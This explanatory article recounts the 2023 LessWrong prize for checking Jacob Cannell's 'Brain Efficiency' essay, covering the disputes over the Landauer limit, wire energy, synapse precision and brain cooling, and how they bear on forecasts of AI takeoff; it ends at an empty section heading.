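# The 2023 LessWrong prize for checking Jacob Cannell's "Brain Efficiency" claims

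## What Cannell argued in 2022

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a member of the LessWrong forum, offered $250 for serious checks of Jacob Cannell's essay on the physical limits of computing and the efficiency of the human brain. In the announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that he would reward entries that deepened the debate and would not judge who was right. Four participants received $150 each in July 2023. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel reported that he had been sympathetic to the essay but had become much more sceptical.

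In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who has a start-up that trades computing power, asked how far the brain is from the best that physics allows. The answer matters for forecasts of takeoff, the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. If computers could become a million times more energy-efficient than a brain, an AI that had just reached human level would have a lot of room to improve and might do so very fast, which LessWrong users call "foom". Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the limit, which would leave little room for improvement.

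### The heat of erasing a bit

The physics starts with a 1961 paper by Rolf Landauer of IBM. *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* describes one bit of memory as a particle that can rest in either of two dips, the left for 0 and the right for 1, with a hump between them. To set the bit to 1, an operator who knows the particle is on the left can push it over the hump and get the energy back on the way down, and an operator who knows it is on the right can leave it alone. Neither routine has to dissipate any energy. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data, and no single push can set the bit to 1 from either dip without friction. A frictionless process could run in reverse, and one starting state would then have to end up in two different places, which the laws of mechanics forbid.

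Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit. Erasing a bit that might be in either of two states leaves it in one, so the memory's entropy (roughly, the missing information about its exact state) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* recounts a 2012 experiment that supports it, in which Eric Lutz and colleagues reached the limit with a particle in a laser trap. The LessWrong explainer *Deconfusing Landauer’s Principle* adds that the experimenters started the particle in each of the trap's two dips half of the time and averaged over many runs. The limit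 applies to that average, so a single erasure may release less heat.

Real switches need more than this, because heat also causes errors. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, which Cannell cites, modelled a switch as an electron behind an energy barrier of height E. The chance that thermal jostling carries the electron over the barrier by accident is exp(−E/kT). With the barrier at exactly kT ln 2 the chance is one half, so the switch holds no information at all. The natural units here are kT, about 0.026 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature, and the electronvolt itself, 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. The formula gives:

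| Barrier | In units of kT | Chance of an accidental switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV (the Landauer limit) | 0.7 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.07 eV (roughly the voltage scale of a neuron) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |
| 0.1 eV | 3.9 | 1 in 48 |
| 1 eV | 39 | 1 in 6 × 10^16 |

Cannell took 0.1 eV as the energy needed for an unreliable bit and 1 eV for a reliable one. Published estimates are similar. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* gives a minimum switching energy of 2 to 4 kT, or 0.05 to 0.1 eV, and a 2008 abstract for a physics meeting, *Will a New Milli-Volt Switch Replace the Transistor for Digital Applications?*, predicted that processing a bit would eventually take about 1 eV. Cannell did get the error rate wrong. A note in his essay gives 1 in 10^25 for 1 eV, but by the formula that rate would take about 1.5 eV. At 1 eV, a chip with ten billion minimal transistors running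 at a gigahertz would make roughly a hundred errors a second, rather than the two a month stated in the essay. The difference of half an electronvolt hardly matters for an argument about orders of magnitude.

The one way around the Landauer limit is to avoid erasing information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs, and the gate has discarded information. A gate that passes on its inputs along with its answer discards nothing, so the limit does not apply to it. Engineers call this kind of computing reversible, and ordinary computing, which erases bits as it goes, irreversible. In 1961 Landauer doubted that a reversible machine could be useful, because a long program would fill the memory with intermediate results. But a machine can copy out its answer and then run its steps backwards to clear those results, and Landauer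 later changed his view. Landauer (1991), in *Information is physical*, wrote that there is no minimum amount of energy a computer must use per step. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, added that people in the 1950s had confused the idea that a signal needs an energy of about kT to stand out from noise with the idea that each logic step must turn that energy into heat, when only discarding information has an unavoidable minimum.

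Cannell accepts that reversible computers are possible but leaves them out of his claim, so every limit in the essay applies only to conventional, irreversible hardware. In the summary he supplied for the prize announcement, he justifies this by arguing that reversible computers have to keep every intermediate bit, lack the automatic error correction that erasure provides at each step, and are very sensitive to disturbance. He expects them, like quantum computers, to arrive only after human-level AI.

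### A price for every nanometre of wire

Most of the volume of a modern chip or a brain is interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between parts. In a brain, this wiring is the axons and dendrites. Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that on a chip, a transistor connects one end of a wire to one of two fixed voltages. The whole wire takes on that voltage, which turns other transistors on or off at the far end. Nothing in this process obviously erases a bit, but the boldest step in *Brain Efficiency* is to calculate the wire's energy use as if bits were erased along its entire length.

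Cannell based his model on a 2012 paper by Ralph Cavin, Paolo Lugli and Victor Zhirnov, *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law*, which treats a computer at the limit of miniaturisation as a surface made of tiny tiles. In Cannell's version, a wire is a row of these tiles, each a minimal computer that only passes its bit to the next and uses the energy needed to handle a bit. He set the tile size to the wavelength that quantum mechanics assigns to an electron, about 1.2 nanometres at 1 eV, which he rounded to 1 nanometre. In the comments under the essay, he argued that every tile uses this energy because the carriers exchange some information with their surroundings whenever they pass the signal on, and so leak energy or pick up noise. Several physicists on the forum rejected this step, and much of the contest was about whether it was correct.

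Granted the tiles, the wire energy follows at once. One electronvolt per bit per nanometre is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. A millimetre contains a million nanometres, so that comes to 160 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell rounded it to 100. With 0.1 eV per tile and heavy error correction to make up for the mistakes, he got about 10. (Slower electrons have longer wavelengths, and the essay's own 3-nanometre tile for 0.1 eV would bring this down to about 5.)

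Real chips fall in this range. One design that Cannell cites, by Sunghyun Park and colleagues in 2013, signals at 40.4 fJ per bit per millimetre. He regarded the fit as strong evidence for the model, which he thought explained why wire energy has improved so little while transistors shrank. Light and superconductors avoid this per-millimetre energy use because they can carry a signal a long way without losing it to the surroundings, but he judged both impractical inside a chip. The wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons, and the optical link he quotes uses 5,000 fJ per bit, so it is more efficient than a wire that uses 100 fJ per bit per millimetre only beyond 5 centimetres.

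For the brain the sum has three factors. Cannell put the total length of its axons and dendrites at about 10^9 metres, a million kilometres, which is 10^18 nanometres. He took an average data rate of 10 bits a second on each stretch of wire, although some neurons manage up to 90. For the wire energy he used the rounded value for reliable signals:

10 bits/s × 10^18 nm × 10^-19 J per bit per nm = 1 joule per second = 1 watt

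Without rounding, the minimum power for the brain's wiring is 1.6 watts. Cannell allowed that it could be about 0.1 watt at lower reliability or lower bit rates. He put the whole brain's power use at 10 watts, so the rounded minimum for wiring is about a tenth of the total.

He checked this against an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who put the energy of one nerve impulse over a millimetre of axon at about 5 femtojoules (fJ), or 5 × 10^-21 joules per nanometre, less than twice the Landauer limit. Merkle's estimate supports the view that axons use little energy. It is also lower than the tile model's 10 fJ for error-corrected signals. Cannell matched it to single-electron tiles working at about 40 millivolts, and the barrier formula predicts that one switch in five would fail at that voltage.

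Cannell used the same energy figures to estimate how close the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most modern AI, is to its efficiency limit. A 2021 GPU makes about 10^19 transistor switches a second on something like 100 watts. At 1 eV each, those switches would need between 1 and 2 watts, so the chip is about two orders of magnitude from its limit. Cannell reduced that gap to about one order of magnitude because he reasoned that each minimal transistor would need perhaps ten minimal segments of wire. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) later estimated, from Landauer's principle and data on real hardware, that conventional processors could become roughly 200 times more efficient, a much larger improvement than Cannell's estimate allows.

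### The synapse as a multiplier

Wiring uses half of the energy, and the computing itself uses the other half. Cannell treats one synaptic operation, in which a synapse processes one incoming nerve signal, as equivalent to a low-precision multiplication and addition of the kind artificial neural networks perform. A digital chip multiplies with logic gates, whereas a synapse is analog and its result is the amount of charge that flows. Each charge carrier behaves a little randomly, so that amount is never exact. Using more carriers makes the randomness matter less but takes more energy.

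Cannell measured the precision of such a device as the information in the carrier count minus the information that noise destroys. With N carriers that each go wrong with probability p, the usual approximation for the noise gives

bits of precision = log2 N − ½ log2 (2πe × N × p(1 − p))

where e is the base of natural logarithms. At the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts p is about 0.06. The factor 2πe × p(1 − p) then comes to 0.96, near enough to 1 to drop out, and what remains is half the base-2 logarithm of N. So 100,000 carriers give 8.3 bits, and each further bit of precision takes four times as many.

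At 0.1 eV per carrier, 100,000 carriers require 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per operation. The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, which fire about once every two seconds on average. That makes 10^14 operations a second, or up to 10^15 if each firing counts as ten elementary operations. This gives 0.16 to 1.6 watts for the whole brain, which Cannell reports as 0.1 to 1 watt.

Nearly all of this argument depends on the choice of 8 bits, for which Cannell gave three reasons. Artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, measurements of hippocampal synapses suggest about 5, and digital multipliers start to beat analog ones at around 8. He also pointed out that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic event, which matches the number of carriers he had derived without using that figure. The match is striking, but it is sensitive to the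 choice of 8 bits because the number of carriers grows exponentially with precision. At 5 bits, the number of carriers and the energy would fall by a factor of 64. Cannell recognized this and replied that synapses vary widely, so the few precise ones dominate the average even if most are far less precise. One of the first questions in the contest was whether a synapse needs that many ions for the work it does.

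### Size, speed, circuits and data

The essay's case centres on energy but extends to four other measures. The brain has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, and 10^18 nanometres of wire one nanometre thick would fill about a millionth of it, so the brain could in principle be up to 100 times smaller in radius. Cannell thought 10 times more likely, and argued that the need for cooling keeps the brain from shrinking. His figure for the heat leaving each square metre assumes a surface of 0.01 square metres, which is too small, because a sphere of the 10-centimetre radius he assumes has a surface of about 0.13 square metres. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell argued that this slowness also saves energy, because energy use rises in proportion to frequency. A brain-like machine that drew 10 watts at a kilohertz would draw 10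 megawatts at a gigahertz. Running slowly lets the brain use its limited energy on an enormous memory that it can use all at once. A GPU keeps most of its memory on separate chips, and under the tile model, reading 10^15 bits across 3 centimetres takes 3 kilojoules, or 300 kilowatts if it happens a hundred times a second.

The evidence on circuits and data is looser, and Cannell presented it that way. People recognise a complex image in 100 milliseconds to a second, which allows only a dozen to a hundred successive steps between brain areas. He inferred that the brain's circuits are about as shallow as they can be. He also took it as a sign of good design that deep learning had arrived at similar structures by a different route. He then compared how people and the AI systems of the day learn from data. Image classifiers roughly matched people. The language model GPT-3 seemed to belong to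 a family that would need a thousand to ten thousand times more words than a person. He wrote that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level at the board game Go after 4 million positions, about as many as a professional sees in ten years of play. But his calculation for that number, 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, gives 400 million.

### From an efficient brain to a slower takeoff

Cannell concluded that the brain's energy efficiency is probably at the thermodynamic limit for a computer of its size, or "within an OOM or so" (order of magnitude) of it. A smaller computer would have shorter wires, and he put the brain within "a few" orders of magnitude of the limit for such a machine. His overall conclusion was that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, the cooling that a head allows, and a lifetime's experience of about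 ten billion moments. This conclusion does not cover reversible computers or machines with a larger power supply.

Cannell's argument about AI depends on Moore's law, the long trend of chipmakers packing more transistors into the same area. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limit, hardware would have about two decades of improvement left after AI had matched the brain, and an AI that designed its own chips might make those gains much faster. If the brain is near the limit, chips will match it only near the end of Moore's law, so human-level AI will arrive when hardware has little room left to improve, and takeoff will be slower. Cannell also argued that if physics pushes efficient machines toward the brain's design, AI will come to resemble the brain and will need something like an upbringing.

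Even so, he did not expect human-level AI to be far off. He thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of how the brain learns, and that anyone who had it could train a brain-sized network in about a month for around a million dollars. Holding the network in memory would take some 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. Each copy would use roughly 1 kilowatt, a hundred times what a brain uses, so even in his account hardware could still become a hundred times more energy-efficient. In the comments he agreed that electricity, at about $2,000 a year per copy, would not make the first such systems too expensive to compete. He expected the supply of chips and power to limit the growth in their numbers later.

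In 2023, a commenter under the prize announcement objected that Cannell's physical claims, even if true, came nowhere near ruling out foom, a very fast AI takeoff. Cannell replied that nobody could prove or disprove foom beyond doubt. He claimed only to have weakened the case made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and the best-known proponent of the idea. Yudkowsky had called evolution's work on the brain grossly inefficient, and had expected sudden gains from molecular machinery and better software. Cannell thought his essay weakened all three points. On software, he argued that evolution had tuned the brain's learning algorithms over the same period as its hardware. That argument relies on the essay's loosest sections, those on circuits and data, and the essay explicitly excludes what it calls software efficiency, which is how well a mind's learned algorithms suit the tasks that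 matter.

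## The contest opens, and the claims about the brain are checked

Gietelink Oldenziel had admired Cannell's essay since it came out and was puzzled that so few people discussed it. He admitted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that he could not assess the analysis himself. He announced the prize on 26 April 2023, during a public quarrel between Cannell and Yudkowsky over how far the brain is from the limits of physics.

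The dispute began with a claim about ions, the charged atoms that neurons use to signal. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote that a brain must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before the neuron can fire again. He concluded that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to perfectly efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution.

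In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) replied that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth" and had treated synapses as simple switches. Some readers defended Yudkowsky by suggesting that he might have meant reversible computers. Cannell thought this unlikely, because Yudkowsky had specifically blamed ion pumping, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with a reversible machine. Cannell also argued that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, Moore's law should not be ending while brains are still more efficient than chips. This argument is weak, because chips may stop improving for engineering reasons long before they get near that limit.

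On 24 April the forum member DaemonicSigil (2023) took Yudkowsky's side in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, arguing that even if the brain were the most efficient computer anyone could build, thermodynamics would not be the reason. Thermodynamics only sets a minimum energy for erasing bits. Moving a bit erases nothing, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. An 8-bit multiplication does not need the 10,000 eV of Cannell's synapse either, since discarding the two inputs erases 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 eV. DaemonicSigil also disputed that a reliable bit must use about fifty times the Landauer limit, because a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that represents the bit.

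The 0.3 eV figure holds only for a multiplier that discards no information between its inputs and its answer. Ordinary logic gates discard bits at almost every step, so this multiplier would have to compute reversibly. Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil had not looked at workable multiplier designs or their wiring, and that his own limits had only ever applied to conventional computers. But when another reader complained that "near thermodynamic limits" sounds much stronger than that, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and had sometimes forgotten to. On 27 April he posted *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, partly as a reply to DaemonicSigil.

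In a footnote to the announcement, Gietelink Oldenziel called DaemonicSigil's post a step in the right direction, but he thought DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might beat the limits Cannell had set for ordinary ones. He still invited DaemonicSigil to enter the contest. A second post was about the energy needed to reliably erase a bit.

### The rules

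Gietelink Oldenziel was the only judge, and he later described his assessment as a layman's. Entrants could check any technical claim in the essay or in Cannell's other posts and comments. The announcement listed wire losses, the Landauer limit, cooling, the brain's working memory compared with a computer's, the end of Moore's law and the merits of different kinds of chip. People were welcome to discuss foom and doom, but he would not count it towards the prize.

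He planned to divide the money among all serious entries. In the comments he added that he would weight the shares by his own estimate of each entry's Shapley value, a game theory formula that splits a joint reward according to what each player adds. He could not check the physics, but he could see whether an objection was new and whether anyone had answered it, so it made sense for him to reward entries that deepened the debate. Because he used this criterion, a prize is no evidence that the winner's physics was correct. Cannell supported the contest and offered to match the $250.

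### Ten thousand molecules for one signal

Yudkowsky made his case again in the comments under the announcement. By his count, each signal crosses a synapse on about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that one neuron releases to act on the next. The cell then has to pump those molecules back. Thousands of ions also cross the membrane to carry the impulse onward, and the cell has to pump those out too. These steps are all irreversible, so he did not see how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. He had skimmed the essay without checking its numbers, and he offered this as a sanity check that the essay seemed to fail. A physicist in nanoelectronics who posts as spxtr agreed that one can obviously imagine a more efficient machine. Another commenter objected that disbelieving the conclusion is not enough, and that a sanity check should find something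 absurd in the argument.

Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on a bit. He said it stores a weight (the strength of the connection), decodes the timing of incoming signals, multiplies the signal by the weight, and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. Storage requires 8 bits of precision, he argued, because a weight has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections. An artificial network that uses its weights without adjusting them can manage with 4 bits or slightly fewer. Cannell estimated that a digital circuit with the same abilities as a synapse would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 eV. Including the wiring multiplies the energy by ten, for a total of at least 100,000 eV, which is ten times his minimum for an analog synapse.

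Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the work takes 10,000 molecules. *Brain Efficiency* does offer an explanation. Its formula gives 6.6 bits of precision for 10,000 carriers, 3.3 bits for 100, and none for a single carrier, so the extra molecules are redundant only if the extra precision is unnecessary.

Cannell and Yudkowsky were closer on the numbers than they sounded. Cannell's minimum of 10,000 eV per synaptic operation is about 560,000 times the Landauer limit, close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. They disagreed about whether the operation needs that much energy, and neither proved his case. Yudkowsky counted irreversible events without showing that some other device could do a synapse's job with fewer. Cannell did not show that the brain needs 8 bits at its synapses, or that using many noisy carriers is the way to get them with the least energy. He softened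 his position during the exchange, telling Yudkowsky that he was not certain synapses work almost as efficiently as physics permits, but believed they strike a reasonably efficient balance between energy, size and speed.

Yudkowsky and Cannell did clear up one misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had thought Cannell was claiming that GPUs are also almost as efficient as possible, which seemed absurd when analog chips promise hundredfold savings. Cannell answered that a GPU running a brain-like network would need about 10^-11 joules just to fetch one 8-bit weight from memory a centimetre away. At 10^14 fetches a second, that is about 1 kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power. The essay does put GPUs within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit for the logic they perform, but a brain could do the same job with far less logic and wiring. Yudkowsky accepted that he had misread this part.

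Experts outside the forum also held different views. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought the brain's computing was very unlikely to be anywhere near the Landauer limit. He mentioned cells that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to send roughly 5 bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), David Wolpert presumed that evolution had highly optimised the brain for thermodynamic efficiency, because the brain uses so much energy. Both could be right, since a brain could be as economical as living cells allow and still use far more energy than the Landauer limit.

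### What a synaptic operation measures

Whether a millionfold improvement is possible depends partly on how many operations the brain performs. In the comments under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell considered a machine that did the brain's work on a millionth of its power, or 10^-5 joules a second. If the work is 10^15 synaptic operations a second, that leaves about 0.06 eV for each one. Cannell called this impossible without fully reversible computing, and it is below DaemonicSigil's minimum for a multiplication. But the essay gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, and the lower figure would leave 0.6 eV for each, which is above that minimum.

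A commenter under the prize announcement thought it was a mistake to compare brains and computers in FLOP/s. Engineers use this unit to rate how many additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a whole computer can do for its user in a second. A one-megaflop machine can take any million pairs of numbers and return a million correct answers a second later. Nobody can use a brain this way on 10^15 pairs of numbers. A synapse may behave like a multiplier over some range of inputs, but that only describes how a scientist would model it.

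The commenter compared this to a gas in a box. Even if simulating the gas in real time takes 10^15 FLOP/s and no shortcut exists, the gas particles are not performing 10^15 FLOP/s. Similarly, the number of synaptic operations may be a measure of the computing needed to simulate a brain synapse by synapse, but it is not a measure of how much a mind needs. The commenter was willing to accept that nobody could run such a simulation on much less than 10 watts. But many of the brain's neurons may be dispensable, just as engineers can prune large artificial networks without changing their behaviour much.

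Cannell replied that the same objection would apply to a student's first experiment on a GPU. The student's network probably contains many useless neurons and wastes most of the chip's capacity, but people still rate the chip by the operations it can perform, because how well a program uses them is a matter of software. He added that a computer doesn't have to accept arbitrary inputs. Engineers build some chips for a single calculation, with every connection fixed, because such chips are far more efficient than general-purpose ones. Cannell thought the brain was both flexible and efficient, since it rewires itself as it learns and then runs on circuits made for the task. He also argued that a physical system counts as a computer only under some mapping between its states and a calculation, so the example of the gas would count against GPUs as well.

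A brain and a GPU that perform the same number of operations per second can still be suited to different kinds of work. A GPU can perform about a thousand arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Ege Erdil, who later won a share of the prize, explained in the thread that multiplying two N-by-N tables of numbers takes about 2N^3 arithmetic operations but only 3N^2 transfers to and from memory, so with large tables the chip can use each number many times. Multiplying one such table by a single list of N numbers uses each entry in the table only once, so the arithmetic units mostly sit idle. Cannell argued that the brain does this second kind of multiplication, with its weights stored where it uses them, and that a GPU is about a thousand times less efficient at it.

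Cannell's reply works as a defence of counting hardware capacity, but it does not answer the commenter's main point that nobody had shown that human thought requires any of those 10^15 operations. Cannell wrote that it obviously requires some of them, and that how many is a question of software efficiency, which he had excluded from his estimate. He argued that the success of deep learning, which he thinks has largely reverse-engineered the brain, puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes the brain wastes its capacity. This argument gives a reason to doubt that the brain wastes much capacity, but no estimate of how much it wastes.

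Joe Carlsmith faced the same difficulty when he estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy. One method in his *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* is to estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He warned that neuroscientists know too little about how the brain processes information for such figures to be robust. He also pointed out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. Such an estimate can therefore suggest that a certain amount of computing is enough, but it cannot show that less would fail.

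### Would a smaller brain overheat?

John Wentworth, another forum member, checked the section of *Brain Efficiency* on size and temperature and concluded that it "basically just fails". Cannell had used the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature of a body that can lose heat only by radiating it. The power radiated per square metre rises with the fourth power of the temperature. If a brain shrinks tenfold in radius and still uses 10 watts, its surface is a hundred times smaller, so each square metre must radiate a hundred times as much heat, and the temperature rises by a factor of 3.16, the fourth root of 100. Cannell started from a temperature near the boiling point of water and arrived at about 1,180 kelvin.

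The essay's starting temperature is wrong because it uses too small a surface area. A ball with the brain's volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres has a surface of about 0.05 square metres, five times the essay's figure. If it radiated 10 watts into empty space, it would settle at about −30 °C. Shrinking its diameter tenfold would bring it to about 500 °C. The essay is right that this shrinking multiplies the absolute temperature by 3.16, but wrong that an uncooled brain of normal size would boil its own blood.

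Wentworth's objection was more basic. Blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip, both by direct contact, so the relevant law is the one for conduction. It makes the heat flow through each square metre proportional to the temperature difference divided by the thickness that the heat has to cross. Wentworth wrote:

q/A = C1 × T_S × R / R^2 = C2 × (T_S − T_E) / R

Here q is the heat flow, A the surface area, R the radius, T_S the temperature of the brain or chip, T_E the temperature of the coolant, and C1 and C2 are constants. The middle expression assumes that power is proportional to the length of the wires, and so to R. Power is also proportional to temperature, because the Landauer limit is. The surface area grows as R^2. In the right-hand expression, the layer that the heat crosses gets thinner as the device shrinks. Halving the radius doubles both the heat per square metre and the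 rate at which heat can escape through each square metre, so R cancels and the temperature stays the same.

Wentworth was not confident that the layer would get thinner in practice, but if it did not, halving the size would at worst double the temperature difference. He also pointed out that engineers can use a colder coolant. The brain is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than the blood, and cooling with liquid nitrogen would make that difference roughly a hundred times larger.

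Cannell replied that the radiation figures showed how hot a device would get without active cooling, for example in a vacuum, and that he had never meant them as real operating temperatures. His stronger reply was that Wentworth had counted only the wiring. Shrinking a brain shortens its wires, but the number of synapses and the energy each one uses stay the same. The heat per square metre from the wires therefore rises in proportion to the shrinkage, while the heat per square metre from the synapses rises with the square of the shrinkage.

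The essay attributes about equal amounts of energy to wires and synapses, so the two arguments can be combined. A tenfold shrinkage would then cut total power only to 55 percent, and each square metre would have to carry 55 times as much heat. Under Wentworth's law, the temperature difference of 2.5 °C would grow to about 14 °C if the layer also became thinner, and to nearly 140 °C if it did not. Scaling down would therefore raise the temperature, contrary to Wentworth's tentative suggestion, but neither result comes close to 1,180 kelvin. Even the smaller difference would kill a living brain, though computer chips routinely run at higher temperatures than that brain would reach.

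Cannell doubted that the thinner layer would help, because each unit of coolant can absorb only a limited amount of heat, and how much coolant can flow through depends on the surface area. He also pointed out that chip manufacturers stack memory in three dimensions but mostly keep fast logic flat, since logic produces much more heat and a flat chip has more surface for removing it. He noted that colder coolant takes energy to refrigerate. A commenter in the thread calculated that this roughly cancels the savings from running colder. At a tenth of the temperature, a machine at the Landauer limit would use a tenth of the power, but pumping its heat back up to the original temperature would use the other nine tenths.

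Cannell said he would clarify the section in several places and might focus on heat per square metre and the cooling it requires. He promised to look into Wentworth's objection and to link to it if he decided the essay needed correcting, but he did not consider the section central to his case. Wentworth pointed out that the essay's argument about speed relied on the same temperatures, since Cannell had written that a brain running at a gigahertz would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Cannell replied that the sentence should perhaps specify an uncooled brain.

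Another commenter suggested a more modest reading, that the brain could be smaller but is the size it is because cooling is a heavy burden for an animal. Wentworth tentatively accepted this but objected that engineers do not face the same constraint. Cannell agreed that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of active cooling, but he thought this mostly irrelevant for an organ that has to run itself and its coolant on a small energy budget.

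## Two disputes over physics: the energy to erase a bit and to send one

Cannell assumed that each reliable bit takes about 1 eV (40 kT) of energy, and he added the same amount for every nanometre of wire. Other participants disputed both steps, and the arguments about wires became the longest and angriest part of the contest.

### Erasing a bit reliably

In the comments under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Cannell compared the Landauer limit to the speed of light. He thought a computer could reach it only by accepting a useless error rate of 50 percent or by running extremely slowly. He took Landauer's model of a bit, a particle that can sit in either of two dips, to represent every way of storing a bit, from dominoes to electrons, so he expected reliable erasure to need tens of kT in any device. DaemonicSigil objected that Landauer had analysed only one way of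 erasing such a bit, and in May 2023 published a second post with a simulation of a better method.

The usual argument for the higher figure starts with an energy wall about 50 kT high between the two states, which keeps heat from flipping the bit. To set the bit to 0, an operator raises the energy of the 1 state until the particle spills over the wall. This takes no energy if the particle is already in the 0 state, because the 1 state is then empty, so the average is about 25 kT. DaemonicSigil pointed out that the wall is needed only while the bit's value matters, so an operator who is about to erase the bit can take the wall down first.

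The simulation has four states in a row. The outer two represent 0 and 1, and the inner two start at a high energy and form the wall. Thermal noise makes the particle hop between neighbouring states on a timescale called τ. Erasure then has two stages:

1. The operator lowers the inner states and raises the outer ones, so the particle moves inward from whichever side it was on. Lowering a state that holds the particle gives energy back, which nearly makes up for the energy spent on raising. The wall has now gone, and the particle hops freely between the two inner states.
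2. The operator slowly raises one of the inner states. The particle has time to leave before the state gets very high, and it ends up in the other one.

This used 0.81 kT on average, close to the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, with a failure probability of 10^-15. With the wall left standing, the simulation used about 20 kT for the same reliability. The lower-energy method took about 1,200 τ, nearly nine times as long as erasing a bit that had no wall to begin with. DaemonicSigil thought a computer could make up for the delay by running more erasing units in parallel.

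Cannell replied that DaemonicSigil had averaged over many trials and confused the result with the energy needed to erase one particular bit reliably. He misread the simulation. Only the energy is averaged, because it varies between erasures, and each erasure succeeds with probability almost 1. His better objection was that the wall must itself consist of particles held firmly in place, so moving it reliably means moving another bit, which someone must then track or erase. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit was, and so carries no information. A spinning wheel with electric charges fixed to its rim could in principle raise and lower the states as it turned. Cannell expected each erasure to slow the wheel, taking about 1 eV of its energy.

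Cannell had supported his figure by quoting Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, who had written that any reliable irreversible device must turn about 1 eV into heat per operation. Frank later commented under the post that he had meant conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away all of its signal energy. More complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer. He added that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial, and that only a detailed study of a concrete device would show whether the saving is realistic. DaemonicSigil replied with a published result on erasing a bit in a limited time, in which the energy above kT ln 2 is a constant divided by the time allowed.

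Frank's comment supports DaemonicSigil on the theory, since tens of kT is not a universal minimum for reliable erasure. It does not contradict Cannell's 1 eV figure as a description of how ordinary chips work, and nobody in the exchange had designed a complete eraser that uses less energy once its controls are included.

### One wire, one voltage

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, did not want to argue about wires until Gietelink Oldenziel talked him into it. He had thought the question hardly mattered for AI, because even if a machine used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker.

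Cannell gave him an argument for the tile model that does not depend on the details of electrons. A wire has to deliver about 1 eV to the device at its far end for the bit to arrive reliably. But the first half of the wire is also a wire, and it has to deliver the bit to the second half, so the total is at least 2 eV. Halving the pieces again brings the total to 4 eV, and so on down to pieces the size of an electron's wavelength.

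Byrnes rejected the idea that the pieces hold separate bits. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he considered a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels 3 centimetres in that time, 300 times the length of the wire, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Copying a bit releases heat because two bits that could have been in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10, 11) end up in one of two (00, 11). Neighbouring pieces of this wire never had different voltages, so there is no such reduction. In the prize thread, he compared Cannell's reasoning to treating every atom in a memory cell's metal plate as a separate bit and concluding that flipping the cell takes billions of copying operations.

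Cannell repeated that each tile picks up noise from its surroundings, and that over many tiles this noise would swamp the signal unless each tile erased it. Byrnes replied that people have been sending binary signals over wires since 1840, and that any such effect should follow from the standard formulas for electrical noise. In those formulas, a metal wire's behaviour depends on its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length, with no separate terms for the electrons' wavelength or the distance they travel between collisions.

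### Why both models fit real chips

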